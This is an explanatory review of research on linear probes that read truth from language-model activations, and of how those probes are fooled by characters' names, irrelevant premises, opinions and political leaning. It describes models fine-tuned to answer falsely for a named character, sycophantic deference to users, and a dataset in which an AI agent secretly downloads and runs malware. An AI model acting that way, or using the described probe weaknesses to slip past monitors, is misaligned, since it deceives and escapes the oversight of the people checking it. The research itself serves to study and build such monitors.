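Five of the probes are supervised. They include logistic regression, the mean difference, and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference using the covariance of the activations. Another supervised probe applies logistic regression to contrast pairs, so it uses the activations for both possible answers instead of one activation from the end of the question. The two label-free probes, CCS and the top-component method, also use contrast pairs.

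The researchers also had to choose a layer without using correct labels for Bob's prompts. They used the "earliest informative layer", the first layer where a probe gets at least 95 percent of its best margin over chance on prompts like those in its training data. For example, if the best AUROC is 0.98, the margin over the chance value of 0.5 is 0.48, and 95 percent of that is 0.456. They would then pick the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.956.

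### Training on one character and testing on the other

The basic test trains a probe on Alice's prompts and applies it to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's expected answer are the same, so the training labels match both. On Bob's prompts, the two answers often differ. The researchers also trained probes on Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's.

Another test keeps Alice as the character but trains the probe on easy questions and tests it on hard ones. The most demanding test combines both changes, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. Later work takes the easy examples from a different task, which is a bigger change than from short sums to long ones.

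Label-free probes can also train on prompts that nobody can label, so Mallen's team fitted CCS and the top-component method on the full data, covering both characters and every difficulty level, and then tested them on Bob's hard questions.

### The gap recovered

A probe's AUROC is hard to interpret here without knowing how well the model itself does. The researchers therefore report how much of the gap between the model's performance for Bob and for Alice a probe recovers:

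gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The probe's score, the floor and the ceiling are all AUROCs against the correct labels. The floor is the score of the model's own output on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of its output on Alice's. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87, a gap of 0.34. A probe that scored 0.785 on Bob's hard questions would recover (0.785 − 0.53)/0.34, or 75 percent, of the gap.

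A probe that ranked statements exactly as the model does for Bob would recover 0 percent. One that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and recover about −9 percent. A score near zero could therefore come from a probe that follows Bob's answers or from one that has learned nothing useful. We can tell which by checking the AUROC on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, which is near 0 for a probe that follows Bob and near 0.5 for one that follows neither character.

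### Supervised probes transferred better

The table gives the percentage of the gap that each probe recovered.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All data to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| Top-component method | 66 | 54 | 36 |

Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best in both transfer tests. In the transfer from Alice to Bob, the other four supervised probes recovered 73 to 85 percent of the gap, and even the weakest of them beat both label-free probes. On harder questions, the best supervised probe dropped 14 points and the label-free probes dropped 12, so the difference between them barely changed.

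These differences look smaller as AUROCs. With the average floor and ceiling, recovering 75 percent of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, and recovering 54 percent corresponds to about 0.71. The label-free probes were clearly worse, but they still ranked Bob's hard questions much more accurately than the model's own answers did.

Label-free methods did worse in the last column, where the training data included Bob's prompts. CCS recovered only 15 percent of the gap (an AUROC of about 0.58), and the top-component method recovered 36 percent (about 0.65). Both had done better with less data when all of it came from Alice's prompts, because the name was then the same in every prompt and the character's answer was always correct, so the probes had no separate "what this character would say" feature to find. But restricting the data to Alice's prompts requires knowing that the model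 answers truthfully for her, which is a kind of supervision even if nobody labels the individual questions.

Prompt wording also mattered. In a test on Mistral 7B with a mixture of prompt templates, the gap recovered fell to −1 percent for CCS and to 6 percent for the top-component method. This is consistent with the results with random words and stated opinions.

### How often probes followed Bob

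Most probes trained on Alice's prompts tracked the truth on Bob's prompts, especially in the middle layers. They were more likely to match Bob's answers in the late layers, where the activations are closer to the model's output. This is one reason to choose an early layer that already contains the answer. Wang and colleagues saw a similar shift in the late layers with users' opinions.

The label-free probes recovered less of the gap than the supervised probes, but they rarely followed Bob's answers. They seem to have been worse at separating true from false in general, rather than switching to Bob's view. Farquhar and colleagues' label-free probes, which did follow Alice's stated opinion, were trained on prompts where her opinion varied at random.

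The choice of layer may matter as much as the choice of probe. When EleutherAI tested its successor to CCS on the quirky models, all the settings that gave full weight to variance worked well at the earliest informative layer. Adding labels was no better than adding variance, and perhaps slightly worse. The advantage of supervision in the original study therefore seems less general, although EleutherAI's supervision term used the mean difference, not logistic regression with contrast pairs.

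EleutherAI also points out that the models were fine-tuned to produce an answer at the end of the question, while contrast pairs take their activations from the answer itself, where the fine-tuning had not trained the models to do anything. This could hurt label-free probes, which require contrast pairs, but it can't fully explain their lower scores because the best supervised probe used contrast pairs too.

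### Problems with some of the datasets

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, reused these datasets with newly fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some models never learned to treat the two characters differently. Llama failed to learn Bob's behavior on science questions, hemispheres and authors, and Mistral failed on authors and modular addition. A probe that tracks truth on such a model has not been shown to resist Bob's wrong answers, because the model never learned to give them. The gap recovered is also useless for these models, because its formula divides by the difference between the ceiling and the floor, which is close to zero.

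Johnston's team also found that the labels in the easy-to-hard splits were badly unbalanced. More than 99 percent of the easy science questions were labeled "true", and more than 99 percent of the hard ones were labeled "false". The population questions were just as unbalanced. If the original splits had the same problem, a supervised probe would have had almost no false examples to learn from. The label-free probes would also have been affected, because normalization needs a mix of true and false examples. The averages over datasets could then partly reflect how each method handles unbalanced labels.

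The single pair of names also makes Bob's prompts easy to recognize. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that flagged them with an AUROC of 0.95, using only activation statistics from Alice's prompts. When Johnston's team replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, detection became harder on most datasets and varied a lot by subject. For Llama, the average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic datasets but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the others. These figures measure how well the detector identifies the kind of character, not whether a statement is true, but they suggest that arithmetic is a poor guide to how models represent Bob's behavior elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues call the manipulations "quite artificial".

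### Why Bob differs from a user with an opinion

Bob's name changes the model's answer, as a user's opinion can, but the name doesn't contain an answer. The model has to compute what Bob would say, whereas with a stated opinion it might only match two words. Compared with prompts that state an opinion, the quirky models are therefore a better test of whether probes detect a simulated character's beliefs, but a worse test of whether an answer written into the prompt interferes with the probes.

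Bob's errors also follow a rule that may require the model to compute the correct answer first. The simplest way to get 87 for 45 + 32 is to compute 77 and then change the first digit. The correct sum would then be present in the middle layers even when the model is about to give the wrong answer. Johnston's team often saw models learn to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob, which is consistent with this explanation. A model that defers to a user does not need to compute the correct answer.

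The fine-tuning also trained every quirky model to give correct answers for Alice on the same task that the probes were later tested on. This may have made truth easier to find in the activations than it would be in an ordinary chat model.

It is also unclear what counts as a wrong answer. If a prompt asks whether Bob thinks Leiria has more than 30,000 people, and Bob thinks it doesn't, "no" is the right answer. A model that answers "no" may be describing Bob accurately instead of saying something false about Leiria. A probe that outputs "yes" is still useful to someone who wants to know about Leiria, but in that case its disagreement with the model is not evidence that the model is lying.

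### Characters whose errors were not trained in

More recent experiments use characters whose mistaken beliefs come from the model's general knowledge rather than from a rule. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They trained logistic regression on plain facts, then used it to score false claims that each character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1.

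Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the scores of these false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True claims that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, so the small change wasn't due to a failure to adopt the role. Prompting alone also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's scores. Both methods did have some effect, though. For all 15 characters, they lowered the scores of false claims less when the character would have believed the claims than when the character would have rejected them.

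A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12. Training that makes models broadly misaligned raised them by 0.28 on false claims about historical atrocities and those responsible. Some kinds of training therefore change the activations as well as the answers, and Bob's behavior was also produced by training.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, got worse results with characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected answers from three models and kept only questions that the models answered correctly when not playing a character. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the characters' false answers. The failures were most common when the true and false answers both appeared under the same character's prompt, so that a probe could not simply detect the character.

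Sturgeon's team put the statements in the user's turn, while von Klinski and colleagues used answers that the models had written. This difference may not explain much, because Sturgeon's team got similar results when it moved the statements to the model's turn. The probes' training data is a more likely explanation. In another of von Klinski's tests, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express the belief. The test checks whether a probe mistakes agreement with the character for truth. Nothing in the probes' original training data discouraged this error.

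Mallen's probes had to generalize less. Their labeled examples came from the same model and the same kind of question as the test, with only the name and sometimes the difficulty changed. Most of the probes in von Klinski's study had to carry over from other datasets to new questions and new characters at once. The best overall was the von Klinski team's own linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with the prompt's instructions.

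## Preceding sentences that should not change the truth

Random opinions and characters' names are artificial context. Ordinary text before a claim sometimes contains good evidence about it, so a probe that never responded to context would also be flawed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes respond to sentences that bear on a claim but not to irrelevant ones.

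### One claim in several contexts

The researchers call the claim a hypothesis and the sentence before it a premise. Their main dataset, EntailmentBank, has grade-school science questions and facts that support the right answers. One question asks whether the main function of a tree's trunk is to provide air or support. The hypothesis is then 'Answering the question with "(B) support" is correct', and each premise also describes a statement as correct or incorrect.

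| Context | Answer in the hypothesis | Statement in the premise | Premise calls it | Proper effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | support | – | – | baseline |
| Supporting | support | A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree | correct | more probable |
| Contradicting | air | A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree | correct | less probable |
| Negated | support | A trunk is a part of a tree for supporting the tree | incorrect | debatable |
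| Unrelated | support | Role means function | correct | none |
| Corrupted | support | Y iguwd my u eekb wi p owwr zen ntxrmvckwn krh sdrf | correct | none |

The real prompts usually contain two or three premises of the same kind. The researchers negate with the word "incorrect" because "not" can negate only part of a sentence. For example, "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children.

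The other dataset, SNLI, describes pictures that the model isn't given. A premise might describe picture A as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. Unrelated premises describe picture B. A model may have information about what trunks are for without a premise, but its only information about the pictures comes from the premises.

### The probes

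Schouten and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and 13B, and OLMo 7B with and without instruction tuning. Their supervised probes were logistic regression and the mean difference. Their label-free probes were CCS and a new variant, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR).

CCR looks for a flat boundary that works like a mirror, so that reflecting one half of a contrast pair puts it as close as possible to the other half. For a direction θ of length 1, the squared distance between x⁺ and the reflection of x⁻ works out to

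|x⁺ − x⁻|² + 4(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻)

Only the second term depends on θ. That term is lowest when the halves are far from the boundary on opposite sides, so CCR favors prominent features, as CCS does. The difference version of Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue analysis optimizes the same product. CCR's advantage is stability. After 1,000 training steps, CCR probes with different random starts had identical accuracies, while the accuracies of CCS probes still varied.

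The researchers trained each probe either on hypotheses alone or on hypotheses that follow affirmed premises. For a supervised probe, the first option amounts to training on plain facts. The second includes context, but that context always bears on the answer, so the probe cannot learn from the labels to ignore irrelevant text. Training on Alice's random opinions is different because the labels contradict those opinions half the time.

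### The error scores

Let p(h) be the probability that the probe assigns to the hypothesis alone, and p(h; q⁺) the probability after an affirmed premise. The premise effect is the difference:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Four error scores are multiples of this effect. In the formulas, q̃ is a corrupted premise, q′ an unrelated one and q⁻ a negated one.

- E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|
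- E3 = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, or 0 if this is negative
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

Suppose a probe gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.50 alone, 0.90 after a supporting premise and 0.70 after an unrelated sentence. The premise effect is 0.40 and the unrelated sentence raises the probability by 0.20, so E2 is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. An E2 of 1 would mean that the unrelated sentence moved the probability as far as the supporting premise did.

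E3 and E4 correspond to two defensible ways of reading a negated premise. E3 penalizes a probe that assigns a hypothesis a higher probability after the prompt calls a supporting statement incorrect, because a reader who trusts the prompt should not do that. A reader who already knows what trunks are for can disregard the word "incorrect", so E4 penalizes a probe for being swayed by it. If the invented probe gives 0.60 after the negated premise, E3 is 0.25 and E4 is 0.75. The two always add up to at least 1, so no probe can do well on both.

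### How far irrelevant sentences moved the probes

The table shows E2, the score for unrelated premises, on EntailmentBank. Each probe comes from the layer where it was most accurate, and its accuracy is in parentheses.

| Probe | 7B, trained without premises | 7B, trained with premises | 13B, trained without premises | 13B, trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCR (label-free) | 1.22 (63%) | 0.67 (87%) | 1.38 (94%) | 0.66 (92%) |
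| Logistic regression | 0.90 (93%) | 0.58 (96%) | 1.45 (93%) | 0.48 (98%) |
| Mean difference | 0.79 (89%) | 0.61 (89%) | 1.20 (94%) | 0.60 (93%) |

Neither label-free nor supervised probes were consistently more sensitive to irrelevant text. CCR had the worst score in three of the four columns, and logistic regression had the worst in the fourth. CCS, when trained with premises on the 7B model, scored 0.55, slightly better than both supervised probes. On SNLI, scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.13 for probes trained without premises and from 0.53 to 0.65 for those trained with them, and neither kind was consistently better.

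Training with premises lowered the score of every probe, but the improvement is partly an artifact of the formula. On the 7B model, it raised the average premise effect for logistic regression from about 0.27 to 0.41. Multiplying each effect by its score gives a shift of roughly 0.24 both times, so unrelated sentences probably moved the probe about as far as before. What changed was its response to relevant ones. (This is only an estimate, because the researchers average the ratios of individual examples and leave out extreme values.)

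By the same calculation, CCR's score of 1.22 corresponds to a shift of only about 0.06, a quarter of the shift for logistic regression. The shift is small because that CCR probe barely responded to any premise, so it isn't evidence of robustness. The score is poor because the probe had found little information about truth.

Some responses to the unrelated premises may not be errors, because these premises are facts that EntailmentBank's creators considered as possible support and rejected, and some could be mildly informative. Random letters can't be informative, but they had similar effects. On the 13B model, E1 was between 1.48 and 1.80 for probes trained without premises, so random letters moved these probes further than real evidence did.

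These scores use absolute values, which count upward and downward shifts equally, and a shift from 0.95 to 0.75 leaves the answer unchanged. The scores therefore don't show that the probes followed the irrelevant text. Alice's opinions were a harder test in this respect because each one favored a particular answer.

### Negated premises, layers and models

On EntailmentBank, probes trained with premises had an E3 between 0.04 and 0.13, which means that a supporting statement rarely raised the probability they assigned to the hypothesis when the prompt had called that statement incorrect.

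On SNLI, however, a logistic regression probe trained with premises on the 7B model raised the average probability of a supported hypothesis from 0.51 to 0.93 after an affirmed description and to 0.77 after a negated one. "The children are wet" got much of the same boost even when the prompt said that the description of children playing in water was wrong. Schouten and colleagues treat the two ways of reading a negated premise as equally valid, but a model that can't see the picture has no knowledge of its own to use instead. The subject matter shared by the description and the hypothesis seems to have affected the probe more than whether the prompt endorsed the description.

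The most accurate layer was not always the most consistent. For probes trained with premises on EntailmentBank, consistency errors were lowest overall at layer 14 of the 7B model and layer 15 of the 13B model, usually a few layers before accuracy peaked. Every layer with better-than-chance accuracy also responded to premises, so no layer let a probe read the model's view of a claim unaffected by context. The 13B model was no more consistent than the 7B model, and it scored worse with probes trained without premises on EntailmentBank.

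In OLMo's later layers, instruction tuning made the probes more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct. The researchers suggest that instruction-tuned models are more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with the model's own evaluation. That would be a disadvantage when a user asserts something false. In the experiments with Alice's opinion, however, the instruction-tuned model was less affected by her opinion.

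### Moving a premise along the truth direction

A probe can read a direction that the model never uses. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The error scores concern coherence. To test use, Schouten's team changed the activations of a premise and measured the effect on the hypothesis after it.

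They ran this test on the 13B model with EntailmentBank. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations of an affirmed premise toward "false" along a probe's learned direction. They shifted only the activations at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and at the period after it, always by the distance between the average true and average false activations. The model then processed the hypothesis, and the same probe scored it.

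Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable and those it contradicted became more probable, by at most about ten percentage points. If the push had simply carried over to later words, both kinds of hypothesis should have moved the same way. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along this direction when it processes related claims.

This evidence is limited because damaging the premise's activations in some other way could also weaken its influence and move both kinds of hypothesis back toward 50 percent. Ten points is also only about a quarter to a third of a premise's usual effect on probes trained with premises, so much of its influence may come through other routes. Finally, the experiment measures a probe's score, which may not match what the model would write.

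Logistic regression was the most accurate probe, but pushing along its direction had a smaller effect than pushing along the CCR or mean-difference direction. A label-free method can therefore find a direction that affects the model's computation at least as much as one learned from labels.

### Relevant text that is not evidence

Newer models respond differently to relevant and irrelevant text. *How Context Shapes Truth* measures how far the truth vector, which points from a false completion to a true one, turns when context precedes the completions. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and 12 to 17 degrees further in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. There was often no such difference for legal documents. In two smaller models, relevant and irrelevant text usually differed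 in their effect on the vector's length, not its angle.

But text can be relevant to a claim without being evidence for it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B processed a role-play where the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The role-play contains no good reason to believe in chakras. Yet afterward, logistic regression tended to classify true answers to questions about chakras as false and false ones as true, though it still separated true from false answers to general science questions.

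The labeled training data in that experiment included one kind of misleading context, "opposite day" prompts, in which the user wants every answer reversed. The probe learned to identify the factual answer in these prompts, but the role-play still misled it. Science fiction stories, which were openly presented as fiction, affected its output much less, so the content of the text can't be the whole explanation.

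### When an expert's opinion is evidence

An expert's opinion can be evidence, but how much it should matter depends on the expert's reliability and on what the model already knows. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, argue that a rational agent should treat a stated opinion as evidence and update by Bayes' rule. For a claim X and an opinion E,

P(X | E) = P(E | X)·P(X) / [P(E | X)·P(X) + P(E | not X)·(1 − P(X))]

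Suppose an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, whether a claim is true or false, says that a claim is false. If the claim's probability was 0.50, it should drop to 0.20. If it was 0.99, as it might be for "Toronto is in Canada", it should drop only to about 0.96. A probe may therefore be working properly if its output changes with the expert's opinion on an obscure question, but it is not working properly if that opinion reverses its answer about Toronto.

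If the expert is right only half the time, Bayes' rule leaves the probability unchanged. Alice's opinions were inserted at random, so they were right about half the time, but the prompt called her an expert whom everyone agrees with. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be correct. By that standard, some movement toward Alice's opinion is reasonable, but ignoring a clearly positive review because she calls it negative is harder to justify.

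A model may also defer to a user's opinion. To separate deference from the opinion's effect as evidence, Atwell and colleagues compare the probabilities a model states with no opinion, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. Any extra shift when the opinion comes from the user is a sign of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison on four frontier models. The models adopted a false answer more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but most often when it came from an apparently credible source.

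In open-weight models, Shapira's team removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users. This also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The two behaviors therefore depend on some of the same weights, which may make it difficult to build a probe that ignores users' opinions but still responds to good evidence.

The right response also depends on the probe's purpose. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factual correctness from faithfulness to a supplied text, where following a false statement is acceptable. Someone checking a summary wants to measure faithfulness, while someone checking a user's claim wants to measure factual correctness.

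The premise experiments could be extended to opinions by telling the model how often the expert has been right. Shapira's team did this for written answers and found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. For a probe, the shift should likewise grow with the expert's stated accuracy, disappear at 50 percent, and stay small on facts the model already knows.

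## The 2026 comparison on mathematics, politics and comment moderation

The 2023 experiments with Alice's opinion did not include a supervised probe trained on plain facts. Canavan and colleagues compared such a probe with label-free probes on the same data. They used Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning and tested it on math problems, political statements and comments from news sites.

The comparison's training rules simulate a task that people can't check. A method may use unlabeled examples of the hard task and labeled examples of a much easier one, but no information about which distractions the data contain or how many of the answers are correct.

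### Three datasets with competing features

The math problems come from GSM8K. Each prompt contains a problem, two solutions written by language models (one right and one wrong), and the claim "Response 1 more correct than Response 2". The prompt asks whether this claim is true or false.

The researchers add one distraction at a time. In the professor version, a sentence such as "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 24" comes before the two solutions and supports one of them, chosen at random. In the punctuation version, one randomly chosen solution gets extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. In the tense version, one solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

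The professor gives a number and the prompts end in "True" or "False", so a probe can't track the professor's opinion just by detecting a repeated word, as it might have done with Alice's.

In the other two datasets, the distraction is part of the text. LIAR contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for factual correctness and an uncorrelated label for political leaning. One version of the prompt asks whether the statement is factually correct, and another asks whether it is left-wing. This partly answers the objection that nobody would insert random opinions into real prompts, because political statements naturally have a leaning.

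Civil Comments contains reader comments labeled for attributes such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt makes a claim about one attribute, for example "This comment is sexually explicit", while another attribute competes with it. Toxicity is partly a matter of judgment, so this dataset mainly tests whether a probe tracks the claim in the prompt rather than the competing attribute.

### The probes

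Every probe scores a contrast pair in the same way. The researchers normalize the two halves as Burns and colleagues did, then project the difference between them onto the probe's direction:

score = θ·(x̃⁺ − x̃⁻)

As with Alice, the subtraction removes the professor's opinion but leaves agreement with it. A probe trained on simple facts can therefore follow the professor only if its direction also picks up agreement.

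| Probe | Source of its direction | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random probe | Random weights | None |
| CCS | CCS loss on the hard task | None |
| Top-component method | Greatest variance on the hard task | None |
| Number-comparison probe | Supervised loss on number comparisons | Number comparisons |
| Mixed-loss probe | CCS loss on the hard task plus supervised loss on number comparisons | Number comparisons |
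| Ensembles | Weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None, or number comparisons |
| Supervised ceiling | Supervised loss on the hard task | Hard task |

The number comparisons come from a dataset by Marks and Tegmark. Canavan's team also tried training on more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but preliminary results on the math problems were similar, so a greater variety of plain facts did not seem to help much. This makes sense if the training data needs to include opinions that conflict with the label, since none of those datasets contains one.

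The researchers also used baselines that asked the model directly and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. One of these, from *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), puts examples in the prompt, labels them with the model's own earlier answers, and repeats this for several rounds.

### Accuracy on the math problems

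Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion. Most stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on the original problems when the punctuation changed, and within 2 points when the tense changed.

These ranges cover probes and prompting methods together, so they don't show which kind of probe lost more. But Canavan and colleagues also write that all the existing methods they evaluated, including the number-comparison probe, did significantly worse on their datasets than on data without such challenges. Training a probe on correct labels for simple facts was therefore not enough to prevent the drop.

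An average loss of 10 points can hide a larger effect. Suppose a probe is right on 80 percent of the original problems, and a professor's opinion, which is right half the time, is then added to each one. The probe is now right on 90 percent of the problems where the professor is right and 50 percent of those where the professor is wrong. Its overall accuracy is 70 percent, a drop of 10 points. But its answers also match the professor's 70 percent of the time, so it tracks the opinion as closely as the truth.

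The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it is the most prominent of the three features. This fits the earlier results with random words and Alice's opinion. However, they infer its prominence from the same drop in accuracy that they want to explain. A more direct test would measure how much of the variance in the contrast-pair differences each feature accounts for.

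The features also differ in their relevance to the answer. A professor's answer is ordinarily evidence about which solution is right, so training to predict text may lead a model to connect it with "True" or "False", whereas the tense of a solution has no bearing on whether its arithmetic is correct.

### Choices that favor the label-free probes

The researchers use correct answers to choose each label-free probe's sign, so its AUROC can't fall below 0.5. The number-comparison probe can score below 0.5 because it keeps the sign it learned from its labels.

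All the probes also use the layer where CCS does best on the original math problems. Finding that layer requires correct answers too, and there is no reason to expect the number-comparison probe to do best there. The choice could also lower the supervised ceiling and make the activations seem less informative than they are.

Finally, every math problem comes with one right and one wrong solution, a balance that suits the normalization step.

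Because these choices favored the label-free probes, the probes' failure is stronger evidence against them. For the same reason, a small advantage for CCS over the number-comparison probe would be weak evidence that CCS is better.

### Political leaning instead of correctness

When the prompt asked whether a political statement was left-wing, all methods matched the political-leaning labels more closely than the correctness labels, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, all methods except ensembles of principal components still matched the political-leaning labels more closely.

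A probe can track a statement's political leaning only in combination with the answer, as with a stated opinion. For example, it could track whether the prompt labels a left-wing statement as correct. A model that tends to treat left-wing statements as correct would encode something close to this combination.

Another experiment, which used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and political opinions that have no correct answer, gives some evidence of such a tendency. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the baseline reusing the model's own answers ended up classifying all the politically liberal opinions as correct. This baseline is a prompting method, so the result only suggests what the probes might have found.

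LIAR is also a hard dataset. *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) tested nine machine learning algorithms on it, using only the text of the statements. Even when trained with labels, they reached a weighted F1 score of only about 0.64 at separating true statements from false ones. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items that should be flagged that were found, and a perfect score is 1.) A language model may do better because it has learned facts that these algorithms lacked. Still, if correctness is hard to predict, a probe can easily match leaning better than correctness.

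Difficulty can't fully explain this result, though. A probe that detected no information about correctness would score around 50 percent on both labels. Because this probe matched the leaning labels, it must have detected leaning in the activations, even though the question in the prompt was about something else.

The results on Civil Comments were similar but less clear-cut. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method's outputs matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better, except for the baseline that reuses the model's own answers. Sexually explicit comments may often be toxic too, so even a good probe for explicitness might match many of the toxicity labels. The LIAR results are stronger evidence because that dataset's two labels are uncorrelated.

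### Ensembles of probes

An ensemble might help if truth is one of several prominent features. Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of weighting the members.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise. Without this rule, probes with opposite signs would cancel out. But random probes tend to agree because they all respond to whatever varies most in the activations, so the rule probably pulls the ensemble toward the most prominent feature.

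The scores of principal components, by contrast, are uncorrelated on the training data by construction, so any two should agree on roughly half the examples. Consensus is therefore a poor way to choose their signs. The benefit may come from including the weaker components, since Schouten and Bloem sometimes found truth in the second or fourth component.

The other weighting scheme uses the number comparisons. It measures each probe's AUROC on them and sets its weight in proportion to

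e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. But if one probe out of 128 has an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest are at 0.5, that probe gets only 30 percent of the total weight. A probe that detects agreement with the professor should have an AUROC of about 0.5, because no professor appears in the number comparisons. Its weight is then low, but its scores on the math problems may be large enough to make up for that.

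The researchers tried to fix this kind of imbalance by rescaling the probes so that their scores had equal variance. This made the ensembles less accurate on the professor prompts, perhaps because it also amplified components that were mostly noise.

The ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but did not solve the problem on Civil Comments. Avoiding leaning is also a fairly weak test, because an ensemble that predicts correctness barely better than chance could pass it, as long as it predicts leaning no better than correctness.

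### The mixed loss

The mixed-loss probe tries to combine the strengths of both kinds of training. It minimizes

loss = CCS loss on the hard task + λ · supervised loss on number comparisons

where λ sets the importance of the labels. The CCS part should find features that matter in the hard task, and the labels should exclude the ones that have nothing to do with truth.

Labels can exclude a feature only if it varies in the labeled data. Suppose the activations contain two values, one for truth and one for agreement with the professor, and agreement is twice as strong. On number comparisons, the agreement value is always zero, so its weight doesn't affect the supervised loss. The table compares two possible probes.

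| Weights (truth, agreement) | Supervised loss on number comparisons | CCS loss on professor prompts | Accuracy on professor prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.049 | 0.0022 | 100% |
| (3, 3) | 0.049 | 0.0011 | 50% |

In this example, both probes classify every number comparison correctly. The probe that also puts weight on agreement has the lower mixed loss for any value of λ, because its outputs are more confident when the professor is right. It is still the worse probe, because its output on the math problems always matches the professor's answer.

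Real activations are messier, and the mixed loss could help with a distraction that also varies in the labeled data. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments, their new methods, including the mixed loss, sometimes did better than the existing ones but did not reliably solve the problem.

### When number comparisons transferred well

The number-comparison probe had a clearer advantage when the training data for the hard task were unbalanced. The test used sequences of ten computer commands from the Ctrl-Z dataset. In the safe sequences, an AI agent tries to complete an assigned task, and in the malicious ones it secretly downloads and runs a dummy malware file. The probe had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones.

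When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only the number-comparison probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, although it was trained only on statements about which number is larger. On the 8B model its AUROC was 0.67, lower than the 0.75 that CCS could reach with balanced training data, so the better method depended on the model and the data.

The number-comparison probe isn't trained on the hard task's training data, so an unbalanced mix of safe and malicious sequences there can't affect it. But it also can't learn from that data which distractions to ignore. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post warned that training on easy examples doesn't work well in practice if they differ too much from the hard ones. The result on the 70B model shows that it can work even when the difference is very large.

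The label-free methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even when half of the training sequences were malicious. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to prominent but irrelevant features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so length was little help in telling them apart.

When all the solutions in the math training set were wrong, CCS and the top-component method did about as well as with balanced data, or better. This was surprising because normalization should have removed the information about truth, as it does in the simple example where every review is positive. When all the solutions were right, both methods did significantly worse, as expected. One possible reason is that wrong solutions vary more in how wrong they look, so some variation related to truth may survive the subtraction, but the researchers did not test this.

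CCS had another problem when Canavan and colleagues combined math problems with political opinions. It separated the examples mostly by which dataset they came from. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. A person would notice the mistake immediately, but a subtler division within a real dataset would be harder to spot.

### Why these failures can go unnoticed

The researchers could measure these failures because they had the correct answers, but label-free probes are most useful when no one has those answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A probe used for this might flag something else, and its users might not find out until it led to a serious failure.

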